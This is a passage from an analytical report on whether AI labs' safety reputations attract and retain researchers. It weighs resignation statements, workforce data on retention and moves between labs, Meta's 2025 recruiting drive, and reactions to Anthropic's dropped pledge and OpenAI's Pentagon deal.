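Five of the seven statements, or 71 percent, cite safety concerns as the reason for leaving, although only 20 percent of the leavers had that reason. The table above also has five pushes among seven people, and that pattern could easily come from a lab where most people leave for ordinary reasons. If an exit agreement silenced four of the five critics, only one of the three remaining statements would cite safety, even though the same 100 people had left for the same reasons. We can infer almost nothing about the share of people who leave over safety from the share of public statements that mention it, unless we also know how likely those people and other leavers are to speak.

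Equity affects what former employees say even if they signed no exit agreement. A former Anthropic employee who still held shares in September 2026 had a financial reason not to alarm investors before the company's listing that November. The incentive is weaker for people who have already sold their shares. Axios notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

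A researcher's next employer can also influence what they say on leaving. Someone who moves to a competitor has a reason to speak well of it, and may want to stay on good terms with the old employer because people in this field often work together again. Schulman's kind words about OpenAI's commitment to alignment could be accurate, polite or both. People who join non-profits have incentives too. Benton was about to join METR when he published his essay calling for companies to submit to independent assessment. He probably took the job because he believed in this, but someone in his position would have a reason to argue for it even if they didn't believe it.

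People who still work at a lab risk their jobs by criticising it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. The four who worked at OpenAI at the time all signed anonymously. By 2026, some staff were more open, such as Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon. But that October, the three people OpenAI had just dismissed wrote that their removal had made colleagues afraid to speak up. A lab that tolerates criticism could look worse than a strict one, because outsiders hear more of its staff's complaints.

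These biases point in different directions. Exit agreements and equity keep some criticism from becoming public, but because people tend to explain only dramatic exits, criticism also looks more common than it is. New employers encourage people to praise them, except when the employer exists to watch the labs. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so the counts can't be corrected for them.

### From what people say to why they moved

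Even a complete and honest resignation statement usually explains the push and leaves out the pull.

In an invented case, a researcher at OpenAI decides that she can no longer accept its approach to safety. She has offers of $1 million from Anthropic and $900,000 from Google DeepMind, and she thinks equally well of both on safety. She picks Anthropic for the money. She truthfully says in public that she left OpenAI over safety, and commentators count her among the people Anthropic attracted with its safety reputation. But she would have joined DeepMind if it had offered another $150,000. Computing power or a friend on the team could have decided her choice just as easily.

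Leike's words are consistent with this. In posts quoted by Lawfare, he complained that his team had been "struggling for compute". Lawfare inferred that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike may have thought so too, but a researcher with that complaint needs an employer that has enough chips and is willing to share them. Anthropic could meet that need whether or not he thought its leaders were more trustworthy than OpenAI's in other ways.

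Resignations attributed to "safety" can stem from different complaints. One former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant factor in leaving, but that bad safety policies had not. A larger safety budget would do little to keep someone with that complaint. Brundage objected to the limits on his publishing, and ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that he also found it hard to be impartial inside the company. A lab could easily relax its publication rules, but no lab could make him independent while it employed him.

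Sometimes people leave because their job has gone. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on policy at OpenAI, left soon after the company broke up his team and told colleagues she couldn't see a place to continue that kind of work there. She also thought she could pursue safe AI better from outside. Her message gives one reason about safety and another about her own job, and she may not have known which mattered more.

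### Why criticism is more believable than praise

Some of this doubt is weaker when leavers criticise a powerful former employer, because they may lose money, friends and future job offers. People don't usually risk that for a complaint they don't believe, so their criticism deserves more weight than a cheerful post about a new job, which risks nothing and pleases the new employer. Kokotajlo is the clearest example, because he refused to sign when he expected the refusal to cost him most of what his family owned.

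Criticism has become less risky since then, though, because OpenAI no longer threatens people's vested equity. It can also bring rewards, since a resignation post can get more than a hundred million views, and an audience that size is valuable to anyone who plans to write, campaign or raise money for a non-profit. A critic in late 2026 still deserves more belief than someone who praises a new employer, but probably less than Kokotajlo did in April 2024.

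Giving up money to make a claim also makes only that claim more believable. Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI but no evidence that he admired Anthropic, and he went to a non-profit. Most of the believable statements are likewise good evidence that something drove people to leave a lab, but no evidence that another lab attracted them.

Two people said something credible about the appeal of a safety reputation. Carlsmith said he prefers Anthropic's attitude to safety to that of some competitors. This is easier to believe because he also explained at length why Anthropic might help to destroy humanity, knowing that his future colleagues would read it. Coxon called Anthropic more responsible than OpenAI when he had given up his Anthropic equity and still held OpenAI shares, so if money had shaped his comparison, it would have favoured OpenAI. His statement is the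 best one on record that a safety reputation can attract a capability researcher.

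## Workforce data on retention and moves between labs

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, and Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, have used public career information to count moves across the industry. Their figures include people who left a lab without saying why, since many of them still update their LinkedIn profiles. The figures cover employees, engineers or researchers in general, so they are better evidence on claim (b), that a safety reputation attracts capability researchers, than on claim (a), that it attracts safety researchers.

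### How long people stay

For each company, SignalFire calculated the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still there at the end of their second year. It was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Jackson (2025) reports in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* that these people were hired between 2021 and early 2023.

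Anthropic was tiny then. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, gives its headcount as 85 at the start of what appears to be 2023. Suppose that it hired 150 people in SignalFire's window, which is probably generous. If each of them had an 80 percent chance of staying, luck alone would produce a margin of

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 150) = 0.064

or about 6 points either way. The 2-point lead over DeepMind amounts to three people out of 150 and means little. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to put down to luck. If OpenAI hired 300 people in the same window, the margin on that gap is about 8 points.

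Meta's 64 percent retention rate covers the whole company, because its AI lab has no LinkedIn page. The figures for the other labs also include people who do no research. SignalFire (2026) found that recruiting, personnel and finance staff, together with lawyers, made up about 17 percent of employees at six AI labs. It didn't publish newer retention rates for the labs.

As a rough benchmark, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reports that just over 52 percent of engineers at major tech companies stay four years. If people kept leaving at the same pace as in their first two years, Anthropic would retain 64 percent over four years (0.80 squared) and OpenAI 45 percent. Anthropic would be somewhat above the benchmark and OpenAI somewhat below it, so both labs probably contribute to the gap between them.

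SignalFire attributes Anthropic's lead to the company's culture, including flexible work, researcher autonomy and career paths that don't require becoming a manager. It doesn't mention safety, and it didn't test any of these explanations. SignalFire uses its data to advise the start-ups it funds, so it has a reason to publish striking results, but no obvious reason to favour Anthropic.

### Separating growth from departures

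Zeki's data are newer and focus more closely on the people who build models. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Zeki counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, and left out managers, executives and interns.

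Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people who join a company for each one who leaves. In 2025 it was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's was about 2, but that figure is for the third quarter of 2026 and may partly reflect more departures from every lab.

A ratio of 22 sounds like extraordinary loyalty, but a company can also get a high ratio by hiring a lot. The two causes can be separated with simple algebra. Growth is arrivals minus departures, divided by the headcount at the start of the year. The exit rate is departures divided by the same headcount. If there are R arrivals for each departure, growth must equal the exit rate times (R − 1), so

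exit rate = growth ÷ (R − 1)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent a year at OpenAI since 2022. Dividing these growth rates by the net number of staff gained per departure gives annual departure rates of about 7 percent for Anthropic (1.52 ÷ 21) and 21 percent for OpenAI (0.97 ÷ 4.7). Adding the growth rate to the departure rate gives the hiring rate, which is arrivals divided by starting headcount.

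| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals for each departure, 2025 | 22 | 5.7 |
| Average yearly growth since 2022 | 152% | 97% |
| Exit rate | 7% | 21% |
| Hiring rate | 159% | 118% |

If Anthropic had lost people at OpenAI's rate while growing at its own, its ratio would have been 1 + 1.52 ÷ 0.206, or about 8.4. Faster growth therefore explains the difference between OpenAI's 5.7 and 8.4, and a lower exit rate explains the difference between 8.4 and Anthropic's actual 22.

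The exact percentages are uncertain because the ratios are for 2025 and the growth rates are averages over several years. OpenAI in particular may have grown more slowly in 2025 than its average, which would lower its exit rate. But the two exit rates would be equal only if Anthropic had grown about four and a half times as fast as OpenAI that year, so it is fairly safe to conclude that OpenAI lost a larger share of its technical staff. SignalFire's retention figures are consistent with this, since they imply that about 11 percent of Anthropic's recruits and 18 percent of OpenAI's left each year.

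The formula can be far off when the growth rate and the ratio cover different periods, as they do for DeepMind. Its research staff grew by an average of 27 percent a year, while its ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The earlier ratio gives an exit rate of 2.5 percent, and the later one gives 27 percent. DeepMind is probably losing people faster than it did in 2023, but the data don't show how fast.

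SignalFire puts yearly attrition among engineers at a dozen large tech companies at about 9 percent. For labs that double in size within a year, a fairer comparison divides departures by average headcount, which gives about 4 percent for Anthropic and 14 percent for OpenAI. Anthropic's low figure could partly be due to its many new employees, since people seldom leave in their first few months, before any of their shares vest. But this can't explain the gap with OpenAI, because at these hiring rates roughly 60 percent of the staff at either lab would have been there for less than a year.

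These data don't show why people stayed. Anthropic's employees held shares that were rising quickly in value, and they would have lost any unvested shares by leaving. OpenAI's employees had a similar incentive, so equity can explain the retention gap only if Anthropic's staff expected a larger gain.

### How lopsided the moves would be without any preference

The best-known figures in this debate are SignalFire's ratios of engineers moving between labs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*, 8.2 times as many engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic as moved the other way, and 10.6 times as many moved from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse.

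Some imbalance would appear even if nobody preferred Anthropic. In a hypothetical industry of 20,000 researchers, 2,000 work at OpenAI and 1,000 at Anthropic, and each lab hires at random from the whole pool. At the hiring rates in the table, Anthropic hires 1,590 people, a tenth of them (159) from OpenAI, and OpenAI hires 2,360 people, a twentieth of them (118) from Anthropic. The flow ratio is 159 ÷ 118, or 1.35.

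The invented headcounts make no difference to this result. OpenAI has twice as many people to lose, but at a given hiring rate it also has twice as many openings. The two effects cancel, and what remains is

neutral flow ratio = Anthropic's hiring rate ÷ OpenAI's hiring rate = 1.59 ÷ 1.18 = 1.35

When SignalFire's report came out in May 2025, Anthropic had recently been growing even faster than Zeki's average. Pasricha reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 within a year, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Combining that growth with the exit rates implied by SignalFire's retention figures raises the neutral ratio to about 2.1. The same method gives a very different result for DeepMind, because slow-growing labs hire few people from anywhere.

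| Moves to Anthropic for each move back | From OpenAI | From DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| SignalFire's figure | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| Expected from growth, using Zeki's averages | 1.35 | 2.9 to 5.4 |
| Expected from growth, using the earlier headcounts | 2.1 | About 9 |

The range for DeepMind comes from its two arrivals-to-departures ratios, and the figure of 9 uses the 2023 ratio. These estimates are rough because Pasricha's headcounts include every kind of employee. Still, growth could explain most of the 11 to 1 ratio from DeepMind, but it doesn't explain the 8 to 1 ratio from OpenAI, which is four to six times the ratio expected from growth.

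SignalFire didn't publish the number of moves behind its ratios. The smallest whole numbers that give a ratio of exactly 8.2 are 41 and 5. If those were the real counts, chance could put the ratio anywhere from about 3 to more than 20. Even 3 is above both neutral ratios, so the direction of the result would not change.

Something other than growth therefore made engineers more likely to go from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. It could have been pay and equity, Anthropic's reputation for safety, or its product, since SignalFire notes that Claude was becoming a favourite among software developers. The ratio doesn't show which of these mattered.

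Anthropic's history could also raise the ratio. Some of its staff had already quit OpenAI, in several cases because they distrusted its leaders, and are unlikely to go back. This means fewer moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, and so a higher ratio, even if Anthropic has no special appeal to engineers now at OpenAI.

Job offer acceptance rates would help here, and SignalFire has since put Anthropic's at 95 percent. That is very high, but there is no matching figure for OpenAI, and many companies make a formal offer only after a candidate has more or less agreed to take it.

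### Two hiring ratios that disagree

In August 2025, SignalFire reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* lists the hiring ratios as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. SignalFire's measure looks similar to Zeki's, but Zeki's figure for Anthropic is 22, about eight times SignalFire's.

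Part of the difference must come from whom SignalFire and Zeki counted. SignalFire selected people with standard engineering titles and left out those with ambiguous ones. Zeki included research scientists and "members of technical staff", a title that Anthropic and OpenAI give to both researchers and engineers. If SignalFire treated that title as ambiguous, it missed much of both labs' technical workforce. SignalFire's report also appeared in August, so unlike Zeki's figure, it can't cover the last months of 2025.

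These differences don't seem large enough to produce an eightfold gap, and SignalFire's ratio is hard to reconcile with its own retention rate. With growth of 152 percent, a ratio of 2.68 would mean an exit rate of 1.52 ÷ 1.68, or 90 percent a year. Even if SignalFire counted every hire since Anthropic's founding, the ratio would mean that 37 percent of all the engineers Anthropic ever hired had left. Anthropic keeps 80 percent of its recruits for two years and hired most of them recently, so it can't have lost that many engineers unless they leave at a much higher rate than its other staff.

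Zeki's ratio of 22 fits much better, since the 7 percent exit rate it implies is close to the 11 percent a year that SignalFire's retention figure suggests. But Zeki recorded so few departures from Anthropic that the ratio is sensitive to any it missed. If it missed one for every one it found, the ratio would fall to 11. The safest conclusion from the two sources is the order they share: Anthropic first, then OpenAI, Meta, and Google or its AI lab.

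### Why capability researchers left DeepMind

Anthropic was the most common destination for people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Zeki found that 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

Anthropic, the lab with the best safety reputation, came first, which supporters of the talent motive could cite as evidence. Meta came close behind without a comparable reputation for safety, and Meta and OpenAI together took 35 percent. If a safety reputation strongly influenced these researchers, the gap between Anthropic and Meta would probably be wider. Anthropic was also growing faster than OpenAI, so it would have taken a large share of the people leaving any lab.

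Nolan spoke to three current and two former DeepMind employees about the departures. They gave several reasons:

- Meta and Microsoft were making offers with a lot of cash.
- Staff were frustrated by Google's position in the AI race, and morale was falling.
- OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before they were listed on the stock market.

Safety isn't among the reasons she reports. Five people are a small sample, and all of them were talking about DeepMind's problems, which encourages answers about why people leave rather than why they choose a particular lab. But they said shares drew people to Anthropic, and shares also drew people to OpenAI.

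DeepMind had also reorganized around Gemini, Google's main AI model, which left less room for open-ended science. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, but "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was holding some back for six months. Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened its appeal. The biologists in Stern's study gave up pay for the freedom to publish, so a lab that takes away that freedom should expect to pay more or lose people.

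The best-known moves were Noam Shazeer's to OpenAI and John Jumper's to Anthropic in June 2026. Shazeer had helped lead Gemini and co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind used to brag that nobody ever left.

The two moves roughly cancel out as evidence about Anthropic's appeal. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic, and Axios notes that one or two important hires can attract others.

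Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, studied how listed companies' past hiring of AI workers related to their later hiring. In the United States, their estimate implies that a company with ten times as many past AI hires as another attracts about 11 times as many new ones, slightly more than in proportion. For other kinds of workers, the figure is about nine. Past hiring may attract new recruits directly, or some companies may be better employers year after year. If past hiring does attract recruits, part of Anthropic's lead would continue for a while even if its original cause went away.

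Some of the reported losses at DeepMind are about what normal turnover would predict. The AlphaFold2 paper, published in 2021, had 29 authors. Zeki found that 13 of them had left, which Nolan describes as heavy losses. If DeepMind keeps 78 percent of people for two years, it should keep 0.78^(5/2), or 54 percent, for five, and so lose about 13 of the 29. Meta's 2023 Llama paper is a clearer case of unusual losses. Only three of its 14 authors still worked at Meta two and a half years later, according to Jackson, while Meta's retention rate would predict about eight.

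Many senior people started their own companies instead of joining another lab. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop. For people who can raise that much money, a lab can't easily match the appeal of founding a company by offering a safety programme or a large salary.

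### Non-compete clauses

Non-compete clauses also affect these figures. Fortune (2025) reported that they can keep DeepMind researchers from joining rivals for up to a year on full pay. Whether a clause can be enforced depends on where the researcher works. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has voided nearly all such clauses since 1872. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British courts will enforce a clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable.

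Year-long paid noncompetes make DeepMind's retention rate look better than it would otherwise. Some people stay because they don't want to spend a year away from a fast-moving field. Also, a researcher who resigns after 18 months and then spends a year on full pay may still list DeepMind as an employer at the two-year mark, and SignalFire would count that person as retained. DeepMind's 78 percent retention rate is therefore weak evidence that its staff are as content as Anthropic's.

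The clauses also reduce the flow from DeepMind to Anthropic, while nothing similar stops Anthropic's Californian staff from going to DeepMind. Even if the clauses only delay moves, they lower the count while moves are increasing. If the number of moves doubles every year and every mover has to wait a year, each year's count is halved. A neutral ratio of 9 would then fall to 4.5, and SignalFire's 10.6 would again look like a real preference for Anthropic. The size of this effect depends on how many DeepMind researchers have such clauses, which isn't public.

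The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoids this problem because both labs employ most of their researchers under California law. This is another reason to give the 8-to-1 ratio more weight than the 11-to-1 ratio.

### What online profiles miss

People write their own LinkedIn profiles and update them when they like, so counts based on profiles can miss departures. Jackson names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta in 2025 and had not changed their public profiles by August. The error is largest for recent moves, and it distorts the figures most for labs with few recorded departures, such as Anthropic, with its ratio of 22.

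Li and colleagues had about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, gathered up to 2024 by Revelio Labs, another workforce-data company. But they stopped their analysis at 2022 because the data on job changes got worse after that. SignalFire's comparison of the labs covers 2023 and 2024. SignalFire uses its own database, which may be better, but the database also relies on public profiles, and the company published no check of how many moves it missed.

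Li and colleagues also warn that profiles may represent some companies, sectors and countries better than others. They treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one employer, so a move between DeepMind and the rest of Google doesn't count as a move. They include only publicly listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic for the whole period. Their study is the most careful academic work on moves of AI staff between companies, but it can't be used to check SignalFire's or Zeki's figures for those two labs.

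A company's current lead in hiring may not reflect a lasting preference among workers. Li and colleagues ranked companies by a method similar to Sorkin's, giving more credit for hires from other highly ranked companies. In the American AI market, about 27 percent of companies in the top tenth dropped out of it each year, compared with fewer than 10 percent in the ranking for other workers. DeepMind had a similar decline, from 12 arrivals per departure to 2 in about three years. Anthropic's 2025 position could change as quickly, whether or not its safety reputation changes.

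### Whether any dataset isolates safety researchers

None of these datasets separates out safety researchers. SignalFire's retention rates cover all employees, and its flow ratios cover engineers. Zeki sorted people who left DeepMind by expertise and found a net loss in language models and a gain in robotics, but the published results have no category for safety. Li and colleagues identified AI jobs with 213 terms in six categories, which include robotics and hardware but not safety.

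The general figures can't replace the missing figures on safety researchers, who are too small a part of the total for their preferences to change the published ratio much. If 82 engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and ten moved the other way, the ratio would be 8.2. If four of the 82 were safety researchers and had stayed at OpenAI instead, it would be 7.8.

The 8 to 1 ratio must therefore come mostly from people who don't work on safety. That makes it relevant to claim (b), and it would be good evidence for that claim if something showed that these engineers cared about Anthropic's safety reputation. So far, the evidence that they did consists of a few individual statements, such as Jacob Coxon's.

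Zeki also excludes managers and executives, so its figures probably leave out Jan Leike, Johannes Heidecke and most of the other safety leaders whose exits made news. The named moves and the workforce data therefore describe largely separate groups of people, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, come closest to separating the groups. They mapped a network of about 60 prominent people and 40 organisations, and concluded that safety-minded researchers who leave a lab tend to go to Anthropic or to new ventures, while commercially minded ones stay at OpenAI or return to it. But they selected people for holding leadership roles, and they had to judge who was safety-minded, which is hard to do without being influenced by where each person ended up. They describe all of Anthropic's founders as leaving over safety, including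 those who, like Tom Brown, had not worked on it. Anthropic and new ventures also make up a large share of the places a senior researcher might go. Lilian Weng, whom they count among the safety-minded people who left OpenAI, has since returned there.

Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff left in 2024. No other published figure yet includes both how many safety researchers there were and how many left.

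A better count is possible without the labs' cooperation. For the AlphaFold2 paper, Zeki started with a fixed list of authors and checked where each had gone. Someone could do the same for everyone listed on a lab's safety papers from a given year, and compare them with those listed on its capability papers from that year. The lists would be short enough to check by hand, so outdated profiles and vague job titles would matter much less.

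If Anthropic's reputation particularly attracts safety researchers, Anthropic should hire a larger share of the safety authors who leave other labs than of the capability authors who do. If it actually hired half of the safety authors and a quarter of the capability authors, a study would need about 55 leavers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Fifty-five safety authors is roughly twice the number of safety researchers whose exits have been reported in the news.

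## How staff responded to sudden changes in pay and in safety reputation

A steady flow of engineers from OpenAI to Anthropic could have many causes, because the labs have differed for years in pay, growth, equity and reputation. A sudden change in one of these can help separate the causes. If a competitor triples its offers in June and nothing else changes, extra departures in July are probably due to pay, whereas reputation probably explains departures that follow a lab's broken safety promise.

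A reliable test needs the date of the change, counts of exits or hires before and after it, and a comparison group that the change did not affect. In an invented example, a lab breaks a safety promise at the end of March, and exits rise from 10 in the quarter before to 25 in the quarter after. At a similar lab that kept its promises, exits rise from 10 to 15 over the same period. Five of the first lab's 15 extra exits would probably have happened anyway, which leaves ten to attribute to the broken promise. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

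Since 2025 the labs have had one very large change in pay and several changes in reputation. None meets all three conditions, though the change in pay comes closest.

### Meta's hiring drive of 2025

After its Llama 4 model was poorly received, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025 and tried to recruit its staff from competitors. Sam Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI employees bonuses of $100 million, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (MacLellan, 2025) reports that multiple sources confirmed offers of that size. Meta reportedly offered one researcher at Thinking Machines $1.5 billion over at least six years, which he at first turned down. Meta disputes that figure.

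Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, a list that software compiled from press reports, comes closest to a count of moves before and after the offers. It lists 50 moves between seven labs from January 2025 to August 2026. June and July 2025 account for 26 of them, or 13 a month, compared with 1.3 a month over the other 18 months. Reporters were watching for such moves that summer, which must explain some of the jump, but a tenfold rise within weeks of the offers is hard to explain by press attention alone.

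Along with the change in pay, Meta was offering a place in a new lab, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had pledged hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers. A researcher short of computing power might have joined for less money than Meta offered.

Over the whole period, Keenable lists 14 moves to Meta from OpenAI, ten from Google DeepMind and two from all other labs combined. Those two are probably the engineers Jackson named, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, so the table counts both as losses for Anthropic. The headcounts are assumed round numbers for mid-2025 and include all staff.

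| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported moves to Meta | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| Assumed headcount | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Moves per 1,000 staff | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At OpenAI's rate, Anthropic would have lost five or six people instead of two. The numerical evidence that its staff resisted Meta's money is therefore a difference of three or four people. If staff at the two labs had been equally likely to leave, two or fewer of the 16 leavers would still have come from Anthropic about one time in eight.

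DeepMind's loss rate is the same as Anthropic's, which weakens the case that Anthropic's low losses are due to its safety reputation. However, DeepMind's noncompete clauses probably kept some people from leaving, and its rate would be twice as high if it had only 3,000 staff.

Other lists of Meta's recruits rank the labs in a similar order. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Meta's first announcement named seven recruits from OpenAI, two from DeepMind and one from Anthropic. NDTV reported on an unconfirmed list of 44 team members that circulated on social media, in which 40 percent (about 18 people) came from OpenAI and 20 percent (about nine) from DeepMind.

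Two Meta recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, each returned to OpenAI after less than a month, The Decoder reports. Their reasons are not public, but OpenAI evidently won them back from an employer known for enormous pay without having the industry's best safety reputation.

### Amodei's refusal to match the offers

Dario Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast that Meta had recruited far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that this was "not for lack of trying". He would not raise anyone's pay in response. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports his argument that an employee whom Zuckerberg happens to target shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He thought only panic and unfair treatment of staff could really hurt the company.

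Benjamin Mann, another co-founder, shared Amodei's view that the mission kept people at Anthropic. According to CryptoRank, he said the company was "much less affected" than others because its people were "so mission-oriented". In a statement to MacLellan, Anthropic listed "our commitment to AI safety" among its reasons for attracting and keeping talent, along with research quality and a record of breakthroughs. This is about as plainly as the company has said that safety helps it recruit, but it didn't say how much each of the three reasons contributes.

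Altman made the same kind of argument with less success. Semafor reported that he told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and hinted that OpenAI was reconsidering its pay. He also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Both chief executives appealed to a mission, so the difference in their staff losses must come from something else, such as how much employees believed them.

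Burleigh supports Amodei's account with SignalFire's retention rates. But Fortune had already published those rates on June 3, so they can't show how anyone responded to Meta's offers that summer.

Meta may have approached fewer people at Anthropic. If it made 60 offers at OpenAI and nine at Anthropic, the moves in the table would mean that 23 percent accepted at OpenAI and 22 percent at Anthropic. Amodei said he had talked to "plenty of people" who turned Meta down, which suggests more than nine offers, but he gave no number and has an obvious interest in saying so. Semafor also took the recruits' backgrounds as a sign that Meta wanted to build models that handle voice and images. Anthropic concentrated on text and code, so it probably had fewer people with those skills.

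Anthropic's equity gave its staff another reason to refuse Meta's offers. The company was valued at $61.5 billion when Meta began its hiring drive. By August 1 it was close to raising money at $170 billion, according to Shibu (2025) in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*. A stake worth $10 million at the first valuation would be worth nearly $28 million at the second.

People who waited did far better. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued its 13.4 billion shares at $1.11 trillion, or 18 times its earlier valuation of $61.5 billion. A stake worth $5.5 million in mid-2025 would have grown to about $100 million, or somewhat less after accounting for new shares issued in between. Nobody could count on this in 2025, but an early employee who expected even part of that growth could have turned down Meta's $100 million for purely financial reasons.

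Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto who talked to some of the researchers involved, told MacLellan that many were betting their equity in a younger company would be worth more than the offer. Others said they cared more about the mission and believed their work could shape the future of civilization. Agrawal didn't say how many gave each reason or where they worked. The second reason also isn't necessarily about safety, since someone who wants to build powerful AI as fast as possible could give it too.

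### The jobs of the people who moved

None of the recruits whose earlier work these reports describe was a safety researcher. According to The Decoder, they included co-developers of GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models, a Gemini researcher from DeepMind and a specialist in perception for self-driving cars. Pobar was returning to a company where he had spent more than a decade, so the size of the offer might have had little to do with one of Anthropic's two losses.

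Meta's recruiting drive is therefore evidence about claim (b), on capability researchers, but provides almost none about claim (a), on safety researchers, because Meta doesn't seem to have pursued them. Safety researchers at Anthropic might have refused $100 million at a much higher rate than their colleagues, or at the same rate. We can't compare the two groups because the offers that reporters described went only to capability researchers.

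### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to stop developing more capable models in certain dangerous circumstances even if its competitors carried on. This was likely to hurt its reputation among people who care most about safety, and critics were still citing it nine months later.

In the same month, Anthropic gave other people a reason to think better of it by refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts on February 27, and that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. A researcher comparing the labs that March had new reasons both to distrust Anthropic and to prefer it to OpenAI. Even perfect monthly records of hires and exits could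 not separate the effects of two events so close together.

No published figures compare Anthropic's hiring, offer acceptance or exits before and after February. SignalFire's 95 percent acceptance rate is a single number, so it can't show a change. Customers' response was easier to see because app stores rank apps every day. Claude reached first place on the US charts after the dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios.

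A few individual decisions suggest that dropping the pledge did not stop people from joining Anthropic. Jacob Coxon joined around May, about three months later, and still chose the company for its safety reputation. Andrej Karpathy joined the same month. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he was to help start a team that would use Claude to speed up pretraining research, which is close to the work that safety critics most want the company to stop. Someone who wanted Anthropic to slow down would be very unlikely to take that job.

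Keenable lists six moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, four of them in June 2026. The Pentagon dispute was in February, so those four came late for a response to it, though noncompete clauses could have delayed some people. They came only days after Anthropic announced on May 28 that it had raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. Jumper's colleagues could also have been following him. The timing is weak evidence, but it fits moving for equity or to join colleagues at least as well as it fits responding to a change in reputation.

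Exits are even harder to interpret. None of the Anthropic safety researchers whose departures made news in 2026 left between March and July. There was very probably no mass walkout, since reporters would have noticed one, but they could easily have missed a smaller response. A hypothetical lab with 300 safety researchers would lose about five in a normal quarter at the 7 percent yearly exit rate that Zeki's data imply for Anthropic's technical staff. If dropping the pledge had doubled that to ten, most of the extra five would probably have left without an announcement.

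Even the lab's own managers might not be sure whether a broken promise had increased exits. With an average of five exits a quarter, chance alone would produce ten or more in about 3 percent of quarters and eight or more in about 13 percent. An increase of half would be nearly impossible to detect within three months. The lack of a visible response is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but very little against a moderate one.

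### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Reports that staff left OpenAI over the agreement include only one clear case, that of Caitlin Kalinowski. She resigned on March 7, writing that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected mainly to how OpenAI had made the decision and said she had deep respect for Altman. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she was "taking a little time" and planned to keep working on "responsible physical AI", but she did not name a new employer.

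OpenAI said that Kalinowski, whom headlines called its robotics leader, had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division and was not a researcher. The Decoder added this statement to its story, *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). If OpenAI's description is right, her exit is not evidence about safety researchers or capability researchers.

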